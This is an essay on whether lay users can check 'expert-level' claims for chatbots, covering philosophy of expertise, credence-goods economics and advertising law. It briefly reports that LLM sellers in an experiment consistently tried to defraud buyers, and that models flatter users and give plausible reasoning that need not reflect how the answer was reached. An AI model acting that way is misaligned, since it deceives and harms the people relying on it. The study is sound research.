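# Expert-level claims for general-purpose language models and users' ability to check the answers

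## What "expert-level" can mean, and why a layperson has difficulty checking an expert

Large language models are the computer programs that generate text in services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Developers train them on very large collections of writing to predict the next word, then train them further to answer questions, follow instructions and hold a conversation. A general-purpose model is one that a company sells for use on any subject, rather than a tool built and tested for one profession. A user can ask the same model about a rash, a lease, a pension or a proof in algebra. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a Google DeepMind paper, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note that people frequently use the models for "deeply specialized advice".

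Advice from general-purpose language models is often described as "expert-level", a claim that matters most to lay users, who are least able to check it. A lay user has no training in the field of the question but may be an expert in another field. For example, a cardiologist who asks for legal advice about a boundary dispute is a lay user.

### Four meanings of one phrase

Sometimes "expert-level" refers to exam performance. Researchers give a model the questions from a professional exam and compare its score with the scores of qualified people. Many of these tests are benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models with each other or with people. Marchal and colleagues mention MedQA for medicine and LegalBench for law.

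The phrase can also refer to finished work, as when a model drafts a contract or a referral letter and professionals judge it to be as good as a colleague's. These judges are qualified, and they see the whole product.

A more demanding meaning of "expert-level" is that the model's advice leads a client to the right decision. This depends on what the client thought to mention and how she understood the reply, as well as on the model's knowledge.

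"Expert-level" can also mean having professional standing. A doctor or solicitor holds a licence, owes duties to patients or clients, and answers to a regulator or court for mistakes. Standing is different from quality, so a model that drafts better contracts than a mediocre solicitor still lacks the solicitor's standing.

Philosophers' definitions of expertise divide along similar lines. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions, which is roughly what exams are meant to measure. A later paper, also titled *Experts*, describes a "novice-oriented" account, on which an expert is simply someone who can help laypeople with what they need to know. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on why people defer to chatbots, describes the view that accreditation confers authority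 and the rival view that lived experience can too.

The four tend to occur together in people. Someone who passes the final medical exam has usually also spent years examining patients under supervision and is about to receive a licence, so the exam score is decent evidence of the rest. A model's score does not support the same inference.

A hypothetical exam question describes a 72-year-old woman who has had a headache for two weeks, a scalp that hurts when she brushes her hair, jaw pain when she chews, and one episode in which she lost sight in her left eye for a few minutes. Blood tests show inflammation. The examinee must choose the next step. The correct answer is to start high-dose steroids at once, before a biopsy confirms the diagnosis, because she probably has giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness. A model trained on medical textbooks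 can easily pick that option.

Suppose the woman now asks the model herself. She leaves out the problem with her eye because it got better and she doesn't know it matters. She types that she has been having headaches and that her jaw aches when she eats, and asks whether it could be her teeth. The model sensibly lists a cracked tooth, grinding at night, trouble in the jaw joint, sinus problems and, last, an artery inflammation in people over 50 that needs prompt attention. She books a dentist for the following Thursday. She may lose her sight, even though everything in the reply was true and the model would have passed the exam. A good doctor would have asked about her eyes. A model might ask too, but experiments are needed to find out how often models do and how users then respond.

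Some studies test the model alone by giving it the full case, as with an exam question. Others record what a person decides after consulting the model, so they measure the user and the model together, which is the situation of someone using a model at home. Results from one kind of study do not apply to the other without further evidence.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence, tried on a chatbot

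The reply was accurate in that case. If it had contained a mistake, the woman would have faced a problem that Goldman traces to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 and 1991 that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thinks this is too pessimistic. He considers a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no opinions about the field that she trusts enough to use. He lists five kinds of evidence that might still give her a reason to prefer one of them: the arguments the two offer, agreement from other experts, appraisals by experts on expertise (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

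Goldman lists arguments first but is cautious about them. Much of any expert's argument consists of what he calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot determine. The rest are exoteric statements, which she can check herself. Since she usually cannot assess the esoteric premises, or how well they support the conclusion, she has to judge how the experts perform in debate instead. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman adds that speed and smoothness are poor signs, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too.

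A chatbot is about as fluent as a source can be. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* centers on the observation that people who are fluent in a field's language tend to know some of its content, since they learn both in the same training. Developers train models to produce text that looks like expert text, so the output can have an expert's style whether or not the content is right. Marchal and colleagues report that the step-by-step reasoning current models display can be a plausible explanation for an answer already fixed, so it helps a lay reader less than it seems to. A chatbot user also normally reads only one side of a debate, unlike Goldman's novice, who watches both.

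A layperson can still catch errors that take no expertise to spot. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", it replied that the thesis is named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone who reads the name can see that this is wrong. But when an answer has no such obvious error, its plausibility gives a layperson hardly any reason to accept it.

Agreement among experts looks more promising, and here Goldman has a small piece of mathematics. Let H be a claim, and let X and Y be two sources that both endorse it. On hearing X alone, the novice should multiply her odds on H by

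P(X endorses H | H true) / P(X endorses H | H false).

On hearing Y as well, she should multiply again by

P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, H true) / P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, H false).

If Y always follows X, both parts of the second fraction equal 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. Y's agreement also adds nothing if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, provided Y is just as likely to follow when X is wrong as when X is right. As an invented example, suppose the novice starts at even odds, and a chatbot endorses true claims 90% of the time and false ones 10% of the time. Its endorsement raises her confidence in a claim to 90%. Agreement from a second, independent chatbot of the same quality would raise it to almost 99%, while agreement from a copy of the first would leave it at 90%. If the second chatbot agrees with the first 95% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time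 when it is wrong, its agreement raises her confidence only to about 93%.

A layperson might check one commercial model's answer by asking another. Marchal and colleagues warn that models with overlapping training data and similar objectives may converge in behaviour. Magnus goes further and says that asking several chatbots leaves the user little better off than asking one. That is too strong as a general rule, because the benefit depends on how often the models make the same mistake. Researchers can measure how often this happens, but lay users rarely have the figure.

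Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement by other experts, because the certifying body vouches that the candidate has mastered the field's methods and fundamental facts. A model's closest equivalent is a benchmark score. Marchal and colleagues object that current factuality benchmarks consist mostly of narrow question sets from fixed collections of text. They call for agreed thresholds of competence in each field, with experts supervising the tests, before companies deploy models widely as authorities. Magnus concludes that a chatbot "is just not the sort of thing which could be an authority", because it has a model of discourse and no model of the world. His examples come from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and part of his argument is out of date. He relied on a chatbot's inability to look up the court cases it cited, whereas Marchal and colleagues describe research agents that search many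 sources and cross-check what they find. His point about style is less dated, since it requires only that fluent text can be inaccurate.

To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports with non-profit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, observes that an AI system works without the social and economic pressures that affect a human adviser. However, the company that runs the system does face such pressures, and it writes the system's instructions. Marchal and colleagues also list flattery among the risks, meaning that a model unduly confirms what the user already thinks. Goldman's human experts share this bias only in part. A user who wants to hear that the problem is only her teeth will find it hard to notice.

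In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) accepts that Goldman's five criteria are the right ones but denies that a novice can apply them well. Judging whether a consensus is independent enough to count requires knowing how much deference is normal in that particular science, and judging whether a credential is relevant requires knowing where the field's borders lie. The novice lacks the expertise for both judgments. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when an expert passes judgment in someone else's field, and they treat the result as unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who judges between experts is doing the same thing while being less equipped for it. He thinks that in practice people extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones.

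Levy's hard cases are public controversies such as climate change, in which one side deliberately imitates expertise. A person asking a chatbot about her jaw has the advantage of facing no such campaign, but she also has no rival disputing the answer, so nothing prompts her to question it. Levy's account of extended trust seems to fit chatbots rather well. A user who has had good answers about recipes and train times, from a company whose name she knows, brings that trust to a question about a medicine.

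### Services that buyers cannot judge afterwards

The remaining evidence is the expert's track record, which Goldman considers perhaps the best evidence a novice has. But a track record requires somebody to eventually find out whether the expert was right, and for many services the customer never finds out.

Economists call something a credence good when the buyer cannot judge it even after consuming it, because she did not know what she needed in the first place. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, extending an earlier classification by Phillip Nelson. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate the other categories with everyday purchases. Petrol is an ordinary good, whose characteristics everyone knows. Clothes are search goods: the buyer can inspect them before paying. Wine is an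 experience good: the buyer learns its quality by drinking it.

Car repair is the standard example. A mechanic replaces a part in a car that would not start, and now it starts. The owner can't tell whether it needed the part or only a two-minute adjustment, because the car would work either way. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three problems that can result: undertreatment, when the customer needs a complex repair but gets a simple one; overtreatment, when she needs a simple repair but gets a complex one; and overcharging, when she gets a simple repair but pays for a complex one. The paper also cites a Swiss study of seven major operations, in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of the operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. The study does not show why, but the difference fits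 the idea that patients who can judge the advice receive different treatment.

Two remedies recur in this literature. One is verifiability, which means the customer can see which treatment she received, for instance by asking for the old part. The other is liability, under which the seller has to put things right if the problem persists. Liability is the main economic basis of professional standing, and it works even if the customer doesn't understand the repair.

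Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, put language models into such a market. Four sellers compete for four buyers. Each buyer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and a cure is worth 10 to her. The expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and cures both problems; the cheap one costs 2 and cures only the small one. Only the seller knows which problem the buyer has. Without rules, a selfish seller does best by always giving the cheap treatment and charging the higher price. When models played both sides without liability, no transaction succeeded. The model sellers consistently tried to defraud buyers, and Erlei reduced this by writing concern for others into their objective. Without liability, human buyers were generally less willing to approach a model seller than a human one. In the markets between humans, liability raised efficiency but verifiability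 did not.

Only part of this carries over to a person asking a chatbot for advice. Erlei's sellers diagnose every problem with perfect accuracy, so anything that goes wrong comes from dishonesty. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also set aside differences in the ability to diagnose. A chatbot's user has to worry mainly about error, and overcharging hardly arises because she seldom pays by the treatment. Her position as a buyer is still the same. False reassurance is a kind of undertreatment, a needless trip to the emergency department is a kind of overtreatment, and in many cases she will never learn which she got.

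### When an outcome is enough

A good reply to all this, mostly supplied by Goldman, is that a novice can check a result without following the reasoning behind it. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 that statement was esoteric to nearly everyone, but on the day anyone there will be able to check it by looking up. An onlooker who knows no astronomy can conclude that someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something. Repairs can be checked the same way. If a broken air conditioner runs again after someone names a treatment and it is applied, luck is a poor explanation, because there were so many wrong treatments to choose from.

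The reply holds for much of what people ask chatbots. A user can check whether a spreadsheet formula gives the right total, and a machine can check some answers in programming and mathematics. But the outcome has to appear while the decision can still be corrected. A drafting error in a will may go unnoticed until the person whose will it is has died. The outcome also has to differ from what would have happened anyway. Goldman includes this condition, since his novice observes that treated systems recover faster than untreated ones, but a single patient with a sore throat observes only one recovery. Levy gives the example of brake pads. New pads that work well are evidence that the mechanic can fit pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

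The record must also concern the same source and the same sort of question. A human adviser's competence seldom stops exactly where the client's knowledge does, so a client who finds him right about everything she can check has some reason to trust him on the rest. Magnus found that this inference failed with ChatGPT. In a single conversation, it could give quite a good account of inductive risk, a topic well covered in the literature, and be flatly wrong about a closely related but obscure thesis. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, a theoretical paper without new data, predicts the same pattern at the borders of competence, with confident and coherent errors on problems that resemble familiar ones only on the surface. Companies also keep changing their models, so a good record from last spring may belong to a different system. *When Reasoning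 looks like Hidden Understanding* contrasts a chatbot with an AI-enabled washing machine, which people can learn to trust by using it; the machine does one job, and its owner can see whether the clothes are clean.

Researchers can track the outcomes of thousands of answers and compile records that no single user could. A lay user may then rely on the published count, although, as Levy would point out, she is still taking that count on trust.

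Lange considers and rejects an argument against checking a source with a good enough record. The argument is that if a source is reliably better than you are, you should adopt its verdicts outright, because mixing in your own judgment lowers your accuracy. Lange objects that AI systems lack the signs by which people notice that an expert is failing, such as hesitation or an incoherent explanation, so users may come to think the systems infallible. He would have users defer by default, except when the question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user knows something relevant that the system probably did not consider. The last exception applied to the woman with the jaw pain, but she had no way of knowing that.

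### How many wrong answers get through

Whether checking helps depends partly on three rates. Let a be the model's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. Let d be the detection rate, the share of wrong answers that the user recognises as wrong. Let f be the false rejection rate, the share of right answers that the user rejects. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer, so it happens with a share 1 − d of the wrong answers.

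Every answer is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it. The wrong answers she accepts make up (1 − a)(1 − d) of the total. The right answers she accepts make up a(1 − f). The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore

(1 − a)(1 − d) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − d)].

The table uses illustrative inputs that keep the arithmetic easy and don't come from any experiment. In all three columns, f is 0.05 and the counts are per 10,000 answers.

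| | a = 0.90, d = 0.2 | a = 0.90, d = 0.8 | a = 0.99, d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 8,550 | 8,550 | 9,405 |
| Right, rejected | 450 | 450 | 495 |
| Wrong, accepted | 800 | 200 | 80 |
| Wrong, rejected | 200 | 800 | 20 |
| Wrong share of accepted answers | about 8.6% | about 2.3% | about 0.8% |

A user who accepted everything from the 90% model would be wrong 10% of the time. The weak checker in the left-hand column reduces this only to 8.6%, and she discards 450 right answers to catch 200 wrong ones. With the 99% model, she discards 495 right answers to catch 20 wrong ones. These figures give such a user good reason to defer to the model outright. In general, checking lowers the wrong share of the answers she accepts only if d is greater than f, so someone who rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate gains nothing by it.

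The right-hand column holds d at 0.2 while the model improves, but there is no particular reason to expect d to stay constant. The errors that developers remove may well include the ones that readers notice most easily. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 errors in the left-hand column are glaring and everyone spots them, while the other 800 are subtle and no lay user spots them. If a better model makes no glaring errors and only 100 subtle ones, users catch none of them and d falls from 0.2 to zero. The wrong share of accepted answers is then about 1.1% instead of 0.8%. That is still far below 8.6%, and below what the good checker achieved with the weaker model. But long experience of good answers gives the user less and less reason to look for the errors that remain. The formula also counts every error alike, although a missed arteritis matters more than a wrong train time.

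*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that errors change in this way. Human evaluators judged answers from several models over three rounds. Plain factual mistakes gave way to distortions of meaning behind fluent prose and superficially plausible citations, and the evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks grew denser. The researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring instruments between rounds, so the study cannot show whether the errors changed because the models were better or because the questions were harder.

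A user might raise d without learning the subject if the model's confidence were a good guide to its accuracy. Calibration is how closely someone's confidence, felt or expressed, matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated adviser is 90% sure, he is right nine times in ten, so a client can save second opinions for the times when he is 60% sure. Magnus doubted that chatbots offered any such signal, because the systems he examined used timid or confident wording regardless of whether a claim was true.

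## How companies describe general models as experts, and what advertising law asks them to prove

A user who can't judge an answer from its wording may rely on the model's reputation, and much of that reputation comes from the company selling it. Since mid-2025, several companies have compared their general-purpose models to doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates. The same companies also tell users to check the answers and not to treat them as professional advice.

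### From "medical superintelligence" to "the AGI era"

King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, presented MAI-DxO, a Microsoft research system that has a language model play a panel of doctors who ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis. On difficult cases from a medical journal, it was right up to 85% of the time, compared with 20% for 21 practising physicians. "Superintelligence" usually means ability far beyond the best humans. The evidence was a test with known answers, so the title takes the exam sense of "expert-level" and extends it beyond human experts. The post is much more careful than its title. King and Nori disclosed that the physicians had worked without colleagues or textbooks, and that the system still needed testing on common complaints and had no approval for clinical use. They also wrote that multiple-choice medical exams overstate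 the competence of AI systems.

Elon Musk was less careful the following week, in July 2025, when his company xAI launched its model Grok 4. Axios, in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), quoted him calling it "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything". He also made a narrower claim, which Buntz reported in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* (2025), that the model beat PhD level in every subject "with respect to academic questions". Without that qualification, which limits the claim to exams, it could cover anything, including advice. Musk conceded that the model might at times "lack common sense", according to PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025). Buntz pointed out that xAI had released no data on how often Grok 4 was wrong or made things up.

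The best-known comparison came in August 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-5. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told reporters that GPT-3 had felt like a high-school student and GPT-4 like a college student. The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* quotes him as saying that GPT-5 was like "talking to an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert". Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models* quotes a stronger version, "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything", available on demand to help with whatever the user's goals are. This is "expert-level" in its most demanding sense, where a client gets advice that leads her to the right decision. OpenAI also made a promise that few human experts would make, "the best answer, every time" (Fortune, 2025).

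The written launch material used "expert" in other senses. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) offered "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands", but it compared the model with professionals on finished work. On an internal benchmark with tasks from more than 40 occupations, GPT-5 was comparable to experts or better "in roughly half the cases". The post mentioned a PhD only in a passage about tone, where OpenAI said that it had made the model less flattering and that using it should feel like chatting with a helpful friend who has PhD-level intelligence.

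On its product page for GPT-5, OpenAI again compared using the model to consulting experts. It said this was "like having a team of experts on call" and listed finance and law among the subjects. OpenAI has since edited the page because GPT-6 has replaced GPT-5. The page now specifies that GPT-5 was the company's smartest and fastest model at its August 2025 launch, but the line about the team of experts has no date. OpenAI may have left that line undated because it thinks the comparison to experts, unlike "our smartest model", can't become false.

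Google was more specific about its own model. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) tied "PhD-level reasoning" to scores on two named tests of very hard academic questions, so readers can look up the tests and judge whether the scores justify the phrase. They also claimed the model was highly reliable across a very wide range of topics, although it had answered less than 40% of the questions correctly on one of the two tests.

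Anthropic's health material is the most cautious of the group. Anthropic says its model Claude is designed to include disclaimers that fit the context, admit uncertainty and refer users to health professionals for personal guidance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a bolder comparison about future systems in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.

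In 2026 health became the main subject of such claims. In January OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that users can connect to their medical records. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) stresses that more than 260 physicians had given feedback on the models' answers, and it promises "support that people can trust". This gives the product some of the physicians' professional standing without calling it an expert. Two months later Microsoft announced a similar service. In *Introducing Copilot Health*, Gross, Hames and colleagues (2026) made a forecast about later versions, writing that the company's research "paves the way" to "trusted access to medical superintelligence", which they described as a general physician's breadth combined with a specialist's depth.

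In April 2026, OpenAI said its new ChatGPT for Clinicians had outscored doctors' written answers on a benchmark the company built itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The doctors who wrote those answers had unlimited time and web access. Before the launch, doctors tried the service in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. If each conversation counts as one response, about 28 responses did not get that rating. The service's users are doctors, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists, who have some chance of noticing an unsafe or inaccurate answer.

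In June, OpenAI made a similar claim about the free version of ChatGPT. It reported in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that a panel of physicians had rated the free model's answers above those written by other physicians, who again had unlimited time and the internet but no AI. The panel found that the model missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for missing information, both of which matter to someone who doesn't know which symptoms to mention. But qualified people judged the answers, and no patient had to act on them. OpenAI also reported that the rate of health answers with a flagged factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months, but readers can't tell from a relative fall how many such answers remain.

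By September 2026, OpenAI was describing its model more as a worker than as an adviser. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, had closed a press briefing with the words quoted in the title. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Brockman said he believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Users are badly placed to judge this because each sees only their own tasks. On OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, a customer from Harvey, which makes AI software for law firms, compares the model's legal work to a sharp lawyer's. Fried cautioned that it remained to be seen whether Astra could do such work without critical errors.

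### What the companies tell users not to do

A notice below the ChatGPT text box says that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. When OpenAI released GPT-5, its terms of use told customers not to rely on the output as a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice. Its October 2025 usage policies barred people from using its services to give tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved.

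Executives have also warned against trusting these tools too much. On OpenAI's podcast in June 2025, less than two months before the PhD comparison, Altman said that people trust ChatGPT very highly even though it makes things up, and that it should be "the tech that you don't trust that much". Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, told the BBC in November 2025 that people should not "blindly trust" what AI tools tell them. Google launched Gemini 3 the same week and claimed that it had a high degree of reliability.

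The health products have the most explicit warnings. Gross and colleagues end their announcement by saying that Copilot Health is not intended to diagnose, treat or prevent diseases and is no substitute for professional advice. The Next Web's *Microsoft launches Copilot Health* notes that this disclaimer appears at the bottom of every Copilot Health communication. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health as a 'Dedicated Space' for Medical Questions* reports nearly the same wording in OpenAI's fine print. The wording is probably similar because, under American law, whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on whether its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The disclaimer is therefore written partly for regulators, and it gives patients little help in deciding which answers to doubt.

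The claims and the warnings can both be true. The headlines are mostly about knowledge and the quality of the work, while the disclaimers mostly deny professional standing and responsibility for the decision. Similarly, a retired surgeon who gives her neighbour good advice could truthfully say that she is an expert and that this is not a medical consultation. But someone who reads that she has a team of experts on call is unlikely to separate these meanings, and she probably wants an expert to have the knowledge, do good work, hold the professional standing and take responsibility.

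The warnings also call for checking that many users can't do. On its help page for ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI tells licensed clinicians that they remain responsible for all care decisions and should independently verify information as appropriate. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced the health service's July opening to American adults, gives the general public much the same instruction. A pharmacist can check a dose from her own knowledge or a reference book that she knows how to read. A lay user can compare a lab value with the original report, as OpenAI suggests, but she generally has to ask a professional what the value means. That suits someone preparing for an appointment, the use OpenAI mentions most often, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether she needs one.

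Warnings can also fail to reach the conversations they are meant for. The first version of ChatGPT Health was a separate space within the app, but people with access to it had more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT.

Disclaimers have almost disappeared from models' medical answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images (500 each of mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin). They counted an output as having a disclaimer only if it acknowledged in some way that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice; telling the user to see a doctor was not enough. The share of outputs with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for the written questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05%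 in 2025 for the images.

Under that strict definition, a model that replied "this could be a stroke, call an ambulance" would count as giving no disclaimer, though few doctors would want it to add one. The study also examined only the models' own words, so it would not count a standing notice that the app prints below the conversation. It does show that statements that the model is unqualified had largely disappeared from the answers while the companies were starting to describe the models as experts.

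It is less clear whether the decline in these warnings leaves users worse off. A warning repeated under every answer can't help anyone tell a wrong answer from a right one. If it makes users more suspicious of everything, they will catch more wrong answers but also reject more right ones. It might still lead some people to consult a professional when they otherwise wouldn't have, and the decline removes that benefit.

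### The argument from access

The companies have a serious reply to all of this, which is that many people who ask a chatbot have no expert to ask. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) makes the case for the United States. Seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside ordinary clinic hours. OpenAI also looked at "hospital deserts", places more than half an hour's drive from a general or children's hospital, and counted an average of more than 580,000 health messages a week from them over four weeks in late 2025. (The counts by state, which OpenAI labels as covering a month, add up to only about 555,000, so one of the two labels is probably wrong.)

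The report also describes a woman in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, suddenly lost vision. The family attributed it to tiredness. The daughter typed in the symptoms and the advice her mother had already received, and ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. The mother measured her blood pressure, which confirmed the warning, and went to hospital. She has since recovered 95% of the vision in the affected eye. Unlike the woman with the sore jaw, who didn't mention her eye, this user included the symptom that mattered, and a blood pressure reading could confirm the answer within minutes. OpenAI chose the story, and it doesn't show how often such conversations go well.

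Message counts show demand for the service but don't show that it benefits users. The access argument is still a good one, because for a person with no doctor the fair comparison is with a search engine, a relative or nothing. By that comparison, the model can be worth having without matching a doctor. The argument therefore supports offering the service to everyone, but gives hardly any support to calling it expert-level. If anything, people with no one else to ask most need an accurate description of the service.

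In the same report, OpenAI complains that American device regulators might ask for data on an AI product's performance across every potential disease, which it calls "neither feasible nor necessary". That may well be right as a matter of regulation, but it fits poorly with its chief executive vouching for the product on any topic.

### Puffery, factual claims and substantiation

Regulators and courts require advertisers to have evidence for factual claims, but not for puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that buyers don't take it as a statement of fact. Advertisers must have this evidence, called substantiation, before they make the claim, so testing the claim only after someone complains is too late.

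In Britain the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) applies these rules to non-broadcast advertising through the CAP Code. Its advice for sellers of AI assistants, *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*, dates from August 2026. As an example of puffery, it cites an old ruling on a car insurer that promised to "really solve your problems". The ASA says it may also treat vague promises such as "productivity" as obvious exaggeration or clearly subjective. Its example of a factual claim is an ad saying that an app can work out the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph. The advertiser would need evidence that the app is accurate. Without it, the ASA could find the ad misleading, or even irresponsible if people ended up eating badly.

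The ASA's advice on professional roles is firmer. It recommends against ads implying that an AI service can replace a qualified therapist, and strongly discourages claims that such apps are suitable for emergencies or crises. It has already upheld a complaint about an AI product's ad, which made medical claims without the required authorisation and discouraged essential treatment. These rules apply only to advertising, so a chatbot could give terrible advice about chest pain without breaking the CAP Code, provided its ads made no claims on the subject.

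AI ads have made both kinds of claim for some time. For *'AI' as a Marketing Term* (2024), the ASA collected about 16,000 different AI-related ads over three months. Among those for established goods such as phones and televisions, roughly 70% used general wording like "AI-powered", and the rest named something the product could do. The ASA told these advertisers not to claim that AI does a job better than a product without AI unless they had good evidence. One of its example slogans for newer products was "Ask AI anything you like", which covers questions on any subject but contains no promise about the replies.

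American law is similar. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for objective claims. The evidence needed depends on the kind of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would consider adequate. If an ad refers to a particular level of proof, for example by saying that tests show something, the advertiser must have at least that level of proof.

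Context can turn puffery into a factual claim. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled on Pizza Hut's challenge to its rival Papa John's slogan, "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The court held that the slogan alone was puffery, but that it became a misleading statement of fact once Papa John's ran it alongside ads comparing the two companies' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost, because it had not shown that the claim affected what customers bought.

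### The "robot lawyer"

The closest American precedent on advertising a chatbot as a professional involves DoNotPay, a subscription service that began by helping people contest parking tickets. It called itself "the world's first robot lawyer" and promised that customers could get valid legal documents very quickly and sue for assault without a lawyer. It also said another feature could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the customer's email address.

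In September 2024 the FTC announced a complaint against DoNotPay that treated "robot lawyer" as a factual claim that the company's service performed like a human lawyer. According to the complaint, DoNotPay had never tested whether it did. The complaint also alleged that employees had not checked the quality and accuracy of the documents and advice that most of the legal features produced, that the company had not hired or retained lawyers to check them, and that no one had trained the technology on a comprehensive and current body of federal and state law.

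DoNotPay settled, and the FTC made the order final in February 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and write to people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order forbids it from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence for the claim, but doesn't stop it from offering legal help. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled on whether "robot lawyer" is puffery, and the FTC's account of the missing tests remains an allegation.

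### Is "PhD-level expert in any topic" a factual claim?

OpenAI would have a respectable defence. Altman said that GPT-5 *feels like* talking to an expert, which describes an impression, and his comparison with school, college and doctoral levels was plainly informal. "PhD-level" has no agreed meaning outside a university. A doctorate certifies original research on one narrow subject, so nobody has one in every topic, and a reasonable listener could tell that he wasn't speaking literally. Some listeners discounted the claim. Carissa Véliz of the Institute for Ethics in AI told the BBC that the launch might be "mostly marketing". Altman was also speaking to journalists, and the CAP Code generally doesn't cover press releases and similar publicity.

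Several things count against this. One version of the claim calls GPT-5 a "legitimate" expert without the word "feels", and the written claims can't be excused as remarks at a press briefing. The product page names finance and law, fields in which people pay for advice and lose money when it is wrong. The launch post puts "expert-level" next to test scores and a comparison with professionals, which encourages readers to take the phrase as a summary of the results. The pizza slogan had much the same effect when it appeared beside the ads about sauce. The FTC also took "robot lawyer" literally, though it sounds at least as jokey as "team of experts".

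The case for tolerating puffery is also weaker for this kind of product. The law allows boasting because buyers can discount it. Someone who hears that a pizza is better can taste it. Expert advice is a credence good, meaning that buyers often can't judge its quality even after they receive it, so they have less basis for discounting the boast.

Altman's "feels like" line is probably puffery when it stands alone, and "a team of experts on call" for finance and law is probably a factual claim. If so, OpenAI is in a much better position than DoNotPay, which according to the FTC had tested almost nothing. OpenAI has run many tests, and the dispute would be over whether they support the wording of its claims. Its August 2025 evidence covered a little over 40 occupations, and GPT-5 matched or beat the experts in about half the cases. That would support an ad that stated this result, but not a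 claim about "any topic" or a promise that every user will get what an expert would have given them.

The physician panel of June 2026 is stronger evidence because it compared the free model directly with doctors. It could substantiate the claim that physicians prefer the model's written answers to those of other physicians, at least for conversations like those in the sample. But a claim about consulting an expert also concerns the person asking, so an advertiser would need to know what lay users typed, how they understood the reply and what they then did.

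Disclaimers would not fill the gap. Under the CAP Code, a qualification may clarify a claim but must not contradict it, and the FTC doesn't accept that fine print corrects a misleading headline. "Not a substitute for professional medical advice" arguably clarifies what Microsoft wrote about medical superintelligence, because the superintelligence is a forecast and the warning describes the present product. "Check important info" is harder to read as clarifying a claim to provide an expert in anything. If users have to check a legal answer with a lawyer, the warning in effect contradicts the claim that they already have a legal expert on call.

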